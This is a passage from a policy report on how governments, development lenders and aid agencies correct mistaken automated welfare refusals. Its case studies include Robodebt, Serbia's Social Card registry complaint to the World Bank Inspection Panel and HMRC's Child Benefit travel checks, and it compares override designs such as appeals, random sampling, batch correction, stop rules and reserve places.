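Individual review has improved more. A new Administrative Review Tribunal can publish its important rulings on benefits, which makes it harder for the government to lose a case and continue the same practice without the public noticing. But claimants must still go through an internal review first, and Carney expects few to get further.

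The tribunal's president can also refer systemic problems to ministers, departments and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. Departments have three months to report what they have done, but nothing guarantees they will fix the problem. The first referral concerned software that assigned people's earnings to the wrong fortnights and produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. The department had suspended debt recovery fairly promptly, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. Parliament later dealt with the mistakes through retrospective legislation and a compensation scheme.

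That case is also why Carney rejects rules that protect people only from "high-risk" automation. An error of A$5 a fortnight looks trivial, but across 100,000 people it would add up to A$13 million a year.

Carney's most important criticism is that the reforms leave the causes of Robodebt in place. He draws on Priergaard (2025), who traces the scheme to how Australia makes its budget. Cabinet's spending committee expects departments to find savings. The department that ran benefit offices could not change benefit policy, so it could save money only by cutting the cost of its services or recovering more from claimants. Robodebt was expected to do both and to save A$4 billion or more. South Africa's Treasury put similar pressure on the SRD grant.

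Carney doubts that consulting claimants in advance would help, because governments don't publicise large savings measures before the budget. He would instead launch such schemes as trials that claimants could help to change, and give a regulator the power to enforce standards without waiting for complaints. The finance department would have to accept that the savings might shrink, which may be the hardest part.

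The National Anti-Corruption Commission was more optimistic and made no recommendations, because it thought that changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman should prevent the same kind of corruption. That view doesn't contradict Carney, because it concerns officials who mislead their colleagues or the Ombudsman, and a department under pressure to save money could still choose a bad method and describe it honestly.

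The enforceable rules on automation that the Royal Commission recommended still don't exist. As of November 2026, the government had not announced when it would publish a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had introduced her own bill in September, and the House of Representatives was still considering it. The bill would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain the reasons and guarantee a right to request a review.

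The same article describes a report by the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, on a tool for deciding how much home care older people receive. The report found that the tool often underestimates their needs. The assessors who use it are not allowed to correct its results.

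## Complaints to development lenders and aid agencies

Australians who received false Robodebt notices could challenge them in Australian tribunals and courts. But in countries that borrow from development banks, some of the people who shape a welfare system work for a lender abroad, and a claimant's national tribunal has no jurisdiction over them.

### From a lender's board to a refused household

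In April 2021, the World Bank's board approved an €82.6 million development policy loan to Serbia. This type of loan goes into a government's general budget once the government has carried out agreed reforms, known as prior actions. One of the eight prior actions for this loan was to pass the law that created the Social Card registry, according to the Inspection Panel's *Notice of Registration of a Request for Inspection* (2024). The Panel investigates complaints about the Bank's lending.

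Serbia published the law in February 2021. The Bank paid out the whole loan that December, about three months before the registry came into use, so it could not withhold any of the money if the registry excluded the wrong people.

| Who | Can they change one household's result? | Can they change the system? |
|---|---|---|
| The Bank's board | No | Only through the terms of new loans |
| The Bank's staff, known as Management | No | They can press the government and propose loan terms |
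| Serbia's parliament | No | Yes, by changing the law |
| The labour ministry | Yes, by correcting the registry | Yes |
| The appeal authority | Yes | No |
| The local social work centre | On paper, though some social workers say they can't | No |

Investment loans give a lender more lasting control, because the Bank pays a project's costs as they arise. The loan agreement usually requires the government to adopt an operations manual that the Bank accepts, and to get the Bank's consent before changing it. If the manual sets out a proxy means test, the ministry needs that consent to replace the test. A caseworker who overrides a score may also break the manual's rules, and an auditor could then treat the payment as an improper use of the loan.

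Other loans pay out when a government reaches a measurable result. If a lender pays $10 million once a registry has checked 90% of its files, a ministry that pauses to investigate 20,000 disputed matches gets its money later and earns nothing extra for correcting the mistakes. Serbia's loan documents contained a milder version of this problem. The law was expected to raise the percentage of beneficiaries whose records the registry had verified and updated. By that measure, checking Dinko's file would count as progress, even though the check turned up two cars his father had scrapped years earlier.

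### Three ways to complain to the World Bank

The first is the project's own grievance mechanism, which the Bank's Environmental and Social Standard 10 requires governments to set up for investment projects. People must be able to use it free of charge and without retaliation. The standard deals mainly with how a mechanism receives, records and answers complaints. It doesn't require that anyone be able to overturn an eligibility decision, so a mechanism could answer every complaint on time without ever changing a score.

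The standard doesn't cover development policy loans, so Serbians had to rely on the country's ordinary appeals. According to the Bank's completion report, these appeals lessened the effects of wrongful exclusions.

The second channel is the Grievance Redress Service (GRS), which Bank staff run and which also takes complaints about policy loans. It passes a complaint to the team responsible for the loan, which works with the government to find a solution. A team that knows the right official might get a record corrected quickly, but it can't order a ministry to pay anyone. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) found that people who had complained about projects in Bolivia and Togo generally didn't understand how the GRS differed from the other channels. Interviewees also criticised the lack of information about its procedures and the cases it handles.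 Without that information, outsiders can't tell how often the GRS gets mistakes corrected.

The third is the Inspection Panel, which is independent of Management and reports to the board. It examines whether the Bank broke its own policies and whether this caused harm. Devex's *What you need to know about the World Bank's Inspection Panel* explains that one person can't file a complaint alone; it takes two or more people or a representative. The Inspection Panel's *How to File a Complaint (Request for Inspection)* asks them to describe the harm, how the Bank failed to follow its policies, and their earlier contact with Management. Rosa would need to know that the Bank had financed her country's registry and which Bank policies might apply.

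The Panel accepts complaints from before the board approves a loan until 15 months after the loan closes, except complaints about procurement. Once the Panel registers a complaint, Management has 21 business days to respond. The Panel then recommends whether to investigate, and the board decides. A separate Dispute Resolution Service can mediate only if the Panel has recommended an investigation. The Task Force notes that the Panel has no mandate to recommend remedies. If the Panel finds that the Bank broke its policies, Management writes the plan to correct the problems.

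The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) handles complaints about the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the Bank's private investment arm. The International Monetary Fund has no comparable body for individual complaints, although its loan arrangement with Jordan helped determine how many families the country's cash programme could pay.

### The complaint about Serbia's registry

A 11 Initiative complained to the Panel on behalf of six people on 31 March 2024, with Amnesty International as its adviser. It alleged that the registry had misclassified donations and seasonal earnings, and in some cases had recorded incomes more than five times too high. According to the complaint, social workers couldn't correct these errors, and claimants had no chance to present evidence before they lost money. Some heard of the decision only by word of mouth, which made it harder to appeal. A 11 had won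 some cases at a second-level appeal authority, so a human override existed, but families had to appeal to that level to use it.

The complaint arrived on the last day of the 15-month period. By then the registry had been in use for only about two years, and its records still determine what people have to disprove. Someone who first lost assistance in April 2024 was already too late to complain to the Panel.

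The Panel took almost five months to register the complaint, because it couldn't tell whether Management had had a reasonable chance to respond. Management said earlier emails had been between Amnesty and the Serbian government, with the Bank only copied in. A 11 met Management that July and then asked the Panel to go ahead.

Management argued that the harm was unrelated to the registry. It said the registry combines existing data and adds no eligibility criteria, and that the loan had supported the law on the registry, not the laws on who qualifies. It also said that the registry was not an artificial intelligence system that decides people's rights, and that claimants could correct their data online or use the same appeals as before.

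Management is partly right. Serbian law already counted property and income against claimants, and a family with a real second car could have lost its assistance under the old system. But a registry can change results without changing the criteria, for example by leaving social workers less room to discount old vehicle records. Management's position also fits poorly with the Bank's completion report, which credited the registry with helping the government find errors of both inclusion and exclusion. If the registry leads officials to remove ineligible people, it can also lead them to remove eligible people by mistake.

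After visiting Serbia, the Panel recommended an investigation in November 2024 to establish whether the Bank had looked carefully enough at the risk of wrongful exclusions and of slow, inaccessible appeals. The Inspection Panel's *Public Sector Efficiency and Green Recovery DPL* records that board members then prompted several informal discussions. Management offered a list of actions in May 2025, and the Panel deferred its final decision in October. In December, Management reported its progress and the Panel withdrew its recommendation. The board agreed not to investigate on 18 December 2025, almost 21 months after the complaint.

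According to the Inspection Panel's *Board Approves Panel Recommendation Not to Investigate*, Management had held workshops with civil society groups, most of them representing Roma people. It had also supported training for social workers' supervisors and provided research on social assistance. The training could help if supervisors stop discouraging social workers from questioning a flag. But none of the listed actions reopened a case or gave social workers a way to correct the registry.

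The Panel never ruled on whether the Bank had broken its own policies, and neither its first recommendation nor its withdrawal shows how many exclusions were wrong. The complaint put the number of people affected at about 44,000, and SOLIDAR's *Social Rights Monitor* reports that a similar number had lost their entitlement by March 2024. These figures, like A 11's later figure of 60,000, are close to the net fall in recipients.

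The European Commission has also called for changes to the registry that would make its algorithm transparent and give claimants an effective legal remedy, according to A 11 Initiative. The Commission has some influence over the system because Serbia wants to join the EU, but it can't restore a family's payments either.

### Few complaints and a merger

The complaints process was first used for dams and displaced villages, and complaints about social registries rarely fit it neatly. In a related case, people complained to the World Bank's Inspection Panel that a badly run, World Bank-supported census had undercounted marginalised communities, which would lose funding for social services as a result. The Panel did not recommend an investigation, according to the Bank Information Center's *Statement on the Inspection Panel’s Recommendation*. The Center, which campaigns for accountability at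 development banks, disagreed with the Panel's decision.

A complaint about rebuilding after cyclones in Mozambique got further. The Inspection Panel's *Cyclone Idai & Kenneth Emergency Recovery and Resilience Project* reports that the board approved an investigation in March 2026, partly because the problems might extend beyond the individual cases. The Panel could check the Bank's work in Mozambique against four detailed standards, on matters such as resettlement and public consultation, whereas for Serbia's policy loan it could check only against a more general duty to assess social effects. This may have made the Serbian case harder to pursue, although the Panel did not give it as a reason.

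The Task Force found that the Panel handles few cases relative to the size of the Bank's portfolio, and that its admission rules are stricter than those of comparable bodies. Borrowers don't have to tell people that the Panel exists. The Panel can also reject complaints on procedural grounds. In May 2026 it turned away a complaint about a river project because there was too little evidence that anyone had raised the matter with Management (Inspection Panel, 2026).

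The Panel has defended the requirement that complainants go to Management first. It regards itself as a last resort and fears that it would otherwise receive too many of the cases that the GRS now handles. This worry is reasonable for a small body that investigates policy failures, and a bank can often fix a simple mistake faster than the Panel can register it. The Task Force disagrees because most comparable bodies no longer work as a last resort. Unlike the CAO, the Panel also can't open an investigation on its own initiative, as the Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* notes. So if families don't complain because they don't know that a foreign lender supported the registry, a systematic fault may not reach the Panel.

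In June 2026, the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO into one body. The World Bank (2026) says the new body will report directly to the boards and be easier for complainants to use. Until the merger takes effect, the three bodies continue to operate under their existing rules. The boards have promised that the new policy won't weaken current protections, but that policy was still unwritten as of July, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026). More than 50 civil society groups have asked for a say in choosing the new body's head.

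A single entry point would have spared a Serbian claimant from working out which of the three bodies to approach, but it would not have restored her benefit, because none of them can replace a welfare decision.

### Who owns the decision

Lenders reply to such complaints that borrowing governments are responsible for these decisions. A foreign bank that could overrule a Serbian social worker would not be accountable to anyone in Serbia, and a ministry could blame it for every unpopular refusal. The Serbian government had begun work on the Social Card registry before the loan and kept it after the loan closed. The A 11 Initiative's *A System Adverse to the Poor* (2025) reports that the government invested over 656 million dinars (about €5.6 million) in the registry between 2022 and August 2024.

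Serbia passed its law two months before the board approved the loan, but this timing does not show whether the government or the lender came up with the idea. A prior action always comes before the loan, because the lender pays only for reforms that a government has already made.

The Bank made the registry law a condition of the loan, so it had a duty to examine what that law might do to poor people, even though it did not set Serbia's income limits or choose how to count a funeral donation. Its own policy requires staff to judge whether a reform supported by a policy loan is likely to have significant social effects. That duty applies however much the government wants the reform, so the ownership argument doesn't settle whether the Bank met it, which the Panel had proposed to investigate.

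The argument is weaker for investment loans, because these can build the selection system itself. Human Rights Watch found that by 2023, eight of the ten countries in the Middle East and North Africa that borrow from the Bank had received loans to upgrade their poverty targeting. The Early Warning System's *Strengthening Social Protection for Improved Resilience, Inclusion and Targeting* describes a Bank project in Bangladesh whose first component is a "dynamic social registry". A government can turn down such a loan, but one that has run out of money may have little choice. After signing, a government may need the lender's consent to change the selection method.

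A fair test of who is responsible for the method is whether a ministry could stop using it at any time without losing money. If it could, the decision is the government's in practice as well as on paper. If a payment depends on the method, the lender shares responsibility for the method's predictable mistakes, but not for clerical errors such as a lost file.

### Refugee aid

Humanitarian agencies often make these decisions themselves. In Lebanon, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the World Food Programme (WFP) have used a formula to choose which Syrian refugee families receive cash and food. The formula estimates a family's spending per person from data UNHCR already holds, such as family size and members' ages and education. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid Using Administrative Data* (Altındağ et al., 2021) found that this kind of model ranked families about as accurately as a proxy means test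 that needs a separate household survey.

A refugee family could more easily get a missing child added to its registration file than get a score changed because it left out the father's illness. The number of places in an aid programme may also be fixed, as in Jordan. That number then depends on donors, and refugees cannot appeal to them.

WFP calls its hotlines, help desks and complaint boxes "community feedback mechanisms". An agency can learn from them that something is wrong, but a hotline operator who can only log a call cannot override a result. As with Jordan's appeals, these mechanisms should be judged by how many complaints changed a result.

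Biometric checks test whether a person is who she claims to be, so they need a different kind of override. Farm work and old age can wear down fingerprints until a scanner no longer recognises them. In large registration exercises, UNHCR uses a "litigation desk", where an experienced officer looks at documents, questions the family and settles the case on the spot. This nearly meets the first three tests of an override, provided the officer can also correct the record.

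Such a desk doesn't need many staff. Suppose 10,000 people collect rations in a day and the scanner wrongly rejects 2% of them. If each of the 200 cases takes six minutes, the desk needs 20 hours of staff time, or three officers working seven-hour shifts. Without the desk, those 200 people go home without food, and the agency may record them as absent.

In 2018, Uganda's government and UNHCR used biometrics to verify refugees in the country after allegations that officials had inflated the numbers. They confirmed about 1.1 million people, compared with 1.4 million on the old register. The missing 300,000 included invented names, but also real people who had gone home, moved away or missed the verification. The drop shows that the old register was wrong, but not how much fraud there was or how many refugees lost aid by mistake.

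A biometric record can also cause trouble outside the aid programme. In north-eastern Kenya, some poor citizens had registered as refugees to get food during droughts. When they later applied for national identity cards, their fingerprints were already in the refugee database, so the government treated them as foreigners. A litigation desk at a food distribution couldn't have solved this, because the Kenyan authorities had to recognise them as citizens and remove them from the refugee database.

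### Immunity from the courts

A refugee who loses her rations generally can't sue the agency in a national court. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from legal process unless it waives its immunity, and its agencies have similar protection. The convention also requires the UN to provide some way of settling private-law disputes, but doesn't make immunity depend on this.

UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and thousands of people died. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, saying they would involve reviewing political and policy matters. The victims sued in the United States, arguing that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to offer them another way to settle the dispute. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2016. An agency could also call its choice of a targeting formula a policy matter, which would leave a refugee with only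 the agency's own complaint channels.

Immunity stops a hostile government from using its courts to seize food, punish an agency for feeding a group the government opposes, or force the agency to hand over refugees' data. These are good reasons for immunity, but they don't justify giving the agency that removed a family from aid the final decision on whether it made a mistake. An agency can keep its immunity and still agree to follow an outside reviewer's decisions.

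UNHCR's data protection policy lets refugees ask it to correct or delete inaccurate data, but UNHCR itself decides on the request. Each agency also has an inspector general, who investigates fraud and staff misconduct. A refugee has no misconduct to report if an honest employee scored her family too high. The local charity that hands out the food normally lacks the UN's immunity, so she could try suing it, but it only follows the agency's list.

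Development banks have less protection from lawsuits in the United States. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), a case Indian fishing communities brought over a power plant, the Supreme Court held that the IFC had no more immunity than a foreign government. The communities still lost, because the lower courts found that their case was mainly about conduct outside the United States. A Serbian claimant suing the World Bank in a US court would probably face the same obstacle.

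### Scores within development finance

Development lenders also use formulas to distribute money among countries. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, IDA, gives each country a performance rating and uses it to calculate the country's share. Under the formula that IDA adopted in 2017, and leaving aside minimum amounts and special funds, the share is proportional to

rating³ × population × income per person^(−0.125)

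If two countries have the same population and income, but one has a rating of 3.3 and the other 3.0, the first gets a third more money:

(3.3 ÷ 3.0)³ = 1.33

The arithmetic is automatic, but people largely determine the ratings. Bank staff score each country on 16 criteria, such as the quality of its budget management, and other staff review the scores. Donors and the board can also depart from the formula, as they have for countries in conflict. A family in a low-rated country has no part in these decisions, even though the rating affects how much its government can borrow for a cash programme.

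The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US agency that gives grants to poorer countries, publishes scorecards based mostly on other organisations' data. On many indicators, a country passes by scoring above the median for countries with similar incomes, so it can fail because others improved, much as the Custodio family lost its place when the Darwish family's record changed. But the agency's board makes the final choice and may consider other evidence. Many poor households have no named group of people who can look beyond their score in this way.

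The IFC screens possible investments with an artificial intelligence tool, MALENA, which reads company documents and marks passages about environmental and social risks as positive, negative or neutral. The tool supports an analyst rather than making the decision. An analyst who relies on it could still make an error of omission by missing a risk that it didn't mark. Villagers near a project the IFC financed wouldn't know that software had played a part, but they could complain to the CAO about the harm itself.

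Automated decisions about individuals are more common among the lenders that development banks finance. In 2018, the IFC invested in Branch, which makes small loans through a phone app and uses machine learning on phone data to decide who gets them. Like someone whom Togo's phone model ranked too high, a refused borrower may have no error to point to, because every record about her may be accurate. In Kenya, one of Branch's markets, data protection law at least lets her ask the lender to reconsider a fully automated decision.

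In lending, unlike in cash benefits, a wrong approval can also harm the recipient, because a family that can't repay its loan may lose its land. The CAO investigated this kind of harm in Cambodia, where the IFC had invested in microfinance lenders. The case was about debt and lending practices rather than automated scoring, but it tested the complaint channel that a borrower harmed by a scoring model would have to use.

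The CAO found that the IFC had broken its own policies. The board rejected that finding in June 2026, according to the Bank Information Center's *BIC’s Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability*. The decision meant the IFC did not have to write an action plan for the harm, which included lost land and hunger. The CAO's director general, Janine Ferretti, resigned in response. Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability System* (2026) reports that more than 100 civil society groups and experts protested. Both accounts come from critics, and a board may have sound reasons to disagree with an investigator. But the same board oversees the IFC's investments and will also oversee the merged complaints body.

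## Designs for a working override and their costs

The CAO could investigate what had happened to borrowers in Cambodia, but a board could reject its findings. The designer of an override has to decide whether the agency must obey the reviewer, what starts a review, and how much the reviewer may change. The five designs below differ most in what starts a review.

| Design | What starts it | What the reviewer can do | What it catches | What it misses |
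|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review before an adverse decision | The software proposes to refuse or stop a benefit | Ask questions, disregard a record, approve the benefit | Mistakes that show in the file or in the claimant's reply | Faults that officials also overlook, and people who never applied |
| Fresh review on appeal | The claimant complains to the agency | Admit new evidence and replace the decision | Wrong records and, if the rules allow it, scores that fit badly | People who don't appeal |
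| Tribunal or ombudsman with binding power | The claimant takes the complaint outside the agency | Replace the decision and rule on the law | Mistakes the agency defends, including unlawful rules | Everyone else under the same rule, unless the ruling extends to them |
| Random field checks, then batch correction | Chance, and then a pattern in the results | Investigate fully and reopen every similar case | Common faults, even when nobody complains | Rare faults and one-off mistakes |
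| Simpler or universal benefits | The legislature removes a condition | Nothing, because there is less to decide | Every mistake about the condition it removed | Mistakes about the conditions that remain |

### Asking before the payment stops

HMRC, Britain's tax authority, used a check of this kind in a 2024 pilot and later dropped it. The pilot looked for parents who had moved abroad without telling HMRC but were still claiming Child Benefit, which goes to about 6.9 million families. The Home Office compared airline records with the list of claimants and passed on those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. These records show only that someone intended to travel, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), so experienced staff looked in payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. This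 cleared 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to the rest while it asked them for proof of residence.

When HMRC fully launched the scheme in August 2025, it could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use. It thought the payroll check was too complicated for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had been suspended. By October, it had opened 23,794 enquiries. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 13,700 families had lost payments by mistake, about 9,600 were ineligible, and 500 cases were still open.

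The payroll check would have prevented only some of these mistakes. In the pilot, 46% of the people matched were eligible. The check spared 12% of everyone matched, but another 34% were still wrongly suspended. A parent at home with a baby, for example, has no payroll record. In the full launch the figure was about 59%, but HMRC had also extended the search from one year of travel to five, and it later let people confirm their residence by phone. HMRC thinks the phone calls explain why it found a smaller share of ineligible claimants.

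HMRC made a more important change in March 2026, when it began giving families a month to reply before it suspended their payments. It also brought back the payroll check and stopped flagging people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, many of whom had come home by road. A review before the decision works only if claimants can answer the questions, and HMRC simplified those too. For trips to most European countries, it had been sending families a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which it had written without consulting its own customer service specialists.

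### Appeals inside and outside the agency

A fresh review inside the agency is usually the quickest way to correct a mistaken refusal, because the reviewer works where the file is held. In Australia, a senior official called an authorised review officer conducts the review, and the department allows 49 days for it. Nobody knows how many people lost a Robodebt case at internal review. According to Carney, the department had not tagged Robodebt cases, so even counting those that reached the tribunal meant searching debt files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings.

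An internal reviewer can accept a payslip as evidence, but she is badly placed to rule that her own department's method is illegal. A claimant who wants that ruling needs a reviewer outside the department. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal can make new findings of fact, apply the law afresh and use any discretion the original official had, though it normally follows lawful government policy. An ombudsman could do similar work more informally, but most ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy.

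A binding decision in one case can leave most other people's cases unchanged. About 210 tribunal rulings against Robodebt did not stop it. The tribunal now has a panel of senior members whose rulings the other members must take into account, so people who appeal later should benefit, but people who never appeal may not. Carney also describes how the UK government resisted changing Universal Credit after adverse findings about its treatment of irregular earnings, arguing that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

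An agency can also keep people from reaching the tribunal. During Robodebt, the department delayed or avoided making the formal decision that claimants needed before they could appeal. The law could prevent this by treating any suspended payment or debt notice as a decision from the day it takes effect.

### Random checks and batch correction

Under the designs described so far, a person reviews a case only if the software flags it or the claimant raises it. Random checks of decisions can also find families who were wrongly refused and gave up. If the same fault turns up repeatedly, the agency can correct it for everyone.

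The United States uses the two parts of this design in separate programmes. Its food aid programme, SNAP, has long relied on sampling. Together, states review about 50,000 household files a year, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) rechecks about half of them, according to FOX 4's *USDA*, a local news report. States must correct any benefit errors they find in these files.

USDA also publishes an error rate for cases that states have refused, suspended or closed. *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) puts it at 43.81% nationally for fiscal year 2024, ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. The rate includes procedural mistakes, so it is not the share of people wrongly refused, but it suggests that many states handle refusals badly. New Mexico's rate was 53.56%, and the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* gives a goal of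 1% for the following year.

The best example of batch correction comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and its companion programme for children. States renew people's cover automatically if existing records show they still qualify. In August 2023 the federal regulator, CMS, warned that some state systems were checking eligibility by family instead of by person. Children can often qualify at a higher family income than their parents, so a child could lose cover because a parent no longer qualified.

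CMS told every state to look for the fault, and 30 states reported that they had it. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, those states had to pause the affected terminations, reinstate everyone who had lost cover because of the fault, and adopt temporary safeguards until they had fixed it. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) estimated that nearly 500,000 people would get their cover back, and none of them had to win an appeal first.

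The correction was possible because CMS could describe the fault exactly and states could find the people it affected. To do the same, an agency should record the rule and database entry that caused each refusal. If Telangana had also stored the similarity score behind each match, it could have reopened every case where the names were no more alike than Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault causes 1 in 1,000 refusals, a random sample of 2,000 refusals will contain two such cases on average and has about a one in seven chance of containing none. Complaints are more likely to reveal such a fault.

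### Benefits with fewer conditions

A government can also reduce the need for overrides by asking fewer questions. Britain's Child Benefit, for example, is nearly universal. A claimant must live in the UK and be responsible for a child under 16, or a teenager up to 19 who is still in school or similar education. Nobody estimates the family's income before paying, although the tax system takes back some or all of the money from higher earners. HMRC estimates that it overpaid £270 million because of fraud and error in 2024–25, or 2.0% of what it spent on the benefit.

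A universal benefit would still need a way to correct identity records, and someone at the pay point who could accept another document when a fingerprint scanner failed. Child Benefit does not use a formula that could disqualify a family for owning an old van, but the 13,700 wrongful suspensions came from one of its few remaining conditions, living in the UK.

The case for simpler benefits is strongest where income is hard to measure. Frota cites Kidd and Athias's finding that proxy means tests can have exclusion errors above 70%, and points out that many families live just above the poverty line or repeatedly cross it. Some of this exclusion comes from small budgets rather than bad formulas, and a universal benefit needs a bigger budget.

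The example programme refuses 400,000 of its 1,000,000 applicants and pays the other 600,000 R370 a month. Paying all the applicants that amount would cost another R1.78 billion a year, of which only R266 million would go to the 60,000 people it wrongly refuses. To pay them all with no extra money, the programme would have to cut the payment to R222 a month, so each person it now pays would lose R148. More people would probably apply, too.

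Whether that is worthwhile depends on taxes and on how many of the remaining 340,000 are nearly as poor as those who qualify. A cheaper option is to remove only the worst condition. If most refusals based on student records are wrong, the programme could drop the student condition.

### How many officers each design needs

The staffing figures below are illustrative. They assume one round of decisions a year and 1,400 working hours per officer.

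| Design | Work | Hours | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every refusal | 400,000 cases × 30 minutes | 200,000 | about 143 |
| Hear appeals | 40,000 cases × 2 hours | 80,000 | about 57 |
| Field-check a random sample | 2,000 cases × 5 hours | 10,000 | about 7 |

If 15% of refusals are wrong, the sample would measure that rate to within about 1.6 percentage points. Sampling needs far fewer staff than the other designs, but on its own it would find only about 300 of the wrongly refused people and leave the other 59,700 without their money.

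If officers reviewed every refusal and corrected 40% of the 60,000 wrongful ones, they would correct 24,000, at about eight hours of work per correction. If 10% of the wrongly refused people appealed and half of them won, appeals would correct 3,000, at about 27 hours per correction. Most of those hours would be spent on appeals from people who didn't qualify.

Batch correction can be much more efficient when many mistakes have the same cause. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 sampled refusals relied on student records, and the field checks showed that 60 of those 100 were wrong. Across the programme, about 20,000 people would have been refused for that reason, 12,000 of them wrongly. Asking each college for an up-to-date record might take 15 minutes a case, or 5,000 hours in total. Including the original sample, the agency would have spent 15,000 hours and corrected more than 12,000 mistakes, at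 a little over an hour each. If every mistake had a different cause, it would have corrected only the 300 found in the sample, at 33 hours each.

The number of decisions matters as much as the design. South Africa's SRD system reassesses eligibility every month. If the example programme also decided monthly and made 400,000 refusals each time, reviewing them all would take about 1,714 officers. Reviewing a refusal only when the reason for it had changed since the previous month would be more sensible.

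### A rule for stopping the system

Under a stop rule, the agency commits before launch to halt automated refusals if checks find that more than a set share of them are wrong. The software may keep approving people, but an official decides the cases it would have refused. The agency also reopens earlier refusals that had the same cause.

The limit should apply separately to each reason for refusal. In the example, 15% of all refusals are wrong, so a single limit of 20% would let the system continue even though 60% of the refusals based on student records are wrong. With separate limits of 20%, the agency would halt only the student check. Reviewing those 20,000 cases by hand at 30 minutes each would take about seven officers, compared with 143 if the agency halted every refusal.

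A small sample makes it harder to decide whether to halt an automated check. If 22 of 100 sampled refusals are wrong, the true rate could be from about 14% to 30%. If a month without food money does more harm than a month's overpayment, the agency should halt the check while it takes a larger sample. An outside body, such as the state auditor, should choose the sample and publish the results, because the agency gives up savings if it halts its own system.

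A 20% limit on the share of suspended families who were eligible would have stopped HMRC before the full launch, because the share in its pilot was 39%. HMRC considered the pilot a success because 61% of its enquiries found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had not properly considered how much risk it was willing to take. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries only at the end of October 2025, after families had flooded its phone lines and gone to the press.

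HMRC's restart was more careful. It opened no more than 50 new cases a week at first, with extra quality checks and follow-up calls to claimants, and went up to 100 a week in late April 2026. An agency should have to restart this way after any halt, and should return to full speed only when the error rate in a new sample is below the limit.

American food aid holds states to a numerical limit on payment errors, but the limit could encourage them to refuse eligible applicants. According to USDA, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more must submit a plan to correct the causes. From as early as October 2027, it may also have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of its residents' benefits itself. The rate counts overpayments and underpayments to households in the programme but not wrongful refusals, so a state could lower its risk by turning away applicants whose income is hard to verify. A stop rule for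 refusals would give states a reason not to do that.

### Reserve places

When the Darwish family proved that it no longer owned a car, it took the Custodio family's place. If the programme had set aside money for a fourth place, the reviewer could have paid both families.

The Emergency Social Safety Net (ESSN), a cash programme for refugees in Turkey, had a similar reserve. It chose families by criteria such as single parenthood, disability or having four or more children. These criteria left out some families in serious need, so from December 2018 each local welfare office could add a small number of vulnerable applicants who did not meet them. WFP's *ESSN Mid Term Review* (2021) gives the aim as reducing exclusion errors.

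The programme also changed a criterion that compared all the adults in a household with those able to work. From July 2022, it stopped counting women as working adults because few of them had jobs. Cash Hub (2024) reports that this made the programme much more inclusive. The new calculation applied to every household, whereas local offices could help only as many families as their quota allowed.

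Quotas suit cases that call for judgement, where an office has to compare families with different needs. They are a bad way to correct factual mistakes. If an office has 20 places and 25 families prove that their files list a car they don't own, five would go without only because they came later. A programme should therefore keep two reserves, one to pay everyone who proves a factual mistake and a smaller one for families whose circumstances the formula describes badly.

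In the example programme, 3,000 successful appeals would require a reserve of 0.5% of its 600,000 places. Correcting a batch of 12,000 refusals would require 2%, and the treasury might have to fund that separately. If money remains near the end of the year, the programme can use it to pay the next households on the list.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

A government might adopt all this and still use a formula it should have abandoned. Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for human oversight, and argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such oversight makes this outcome more likely.

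His argument has two steps. The first is evidence that people oversee algorithms badly. They often follow wrong advice, and when they depart from the algorithm's advice, they tend to make the result worse. Training doesn't remove automation bias, and explanations can lead people to trust bad advice more. A deeper difficulty is that agencies usually justify adopting an algorithm by saying it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

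Green argues that the promise of oversight makes bad systems acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics attacked it, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. The agency gets credit when the software works, while the official who approved its decision gets blamed when it doesn't. Green thinks even perfect oversight would make an unjust system harder to oppose.

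Green proposes that an agency should have to publish a report before it uses an algorithm for important decisions. The report would justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that staff can oversee it. The agency would test the combination of people and software in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the software. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green models the proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

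Green's evidence is weaker for welfare than for the courts and police forces that supply many of his examples. A judge who overrules a risk score is making a prediction rather than checking a fact, as Sweden's caseworkers were. Green also defines oversight as human judgement at the moment the algorithm produces its result. An appeal with new evidence comes later and gives the reviewer information the software never had, so most of his findings don't apply to it.

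The legitimacy problem does apply, because human review made the systems in Telangana and South Africa easier to defend without correcting many mistakes. Telangana could point to its in-person checks, and South Africa's Treasury to its appeals. Green's demand for evidence is a good answer, and an agency could partly meet it by planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

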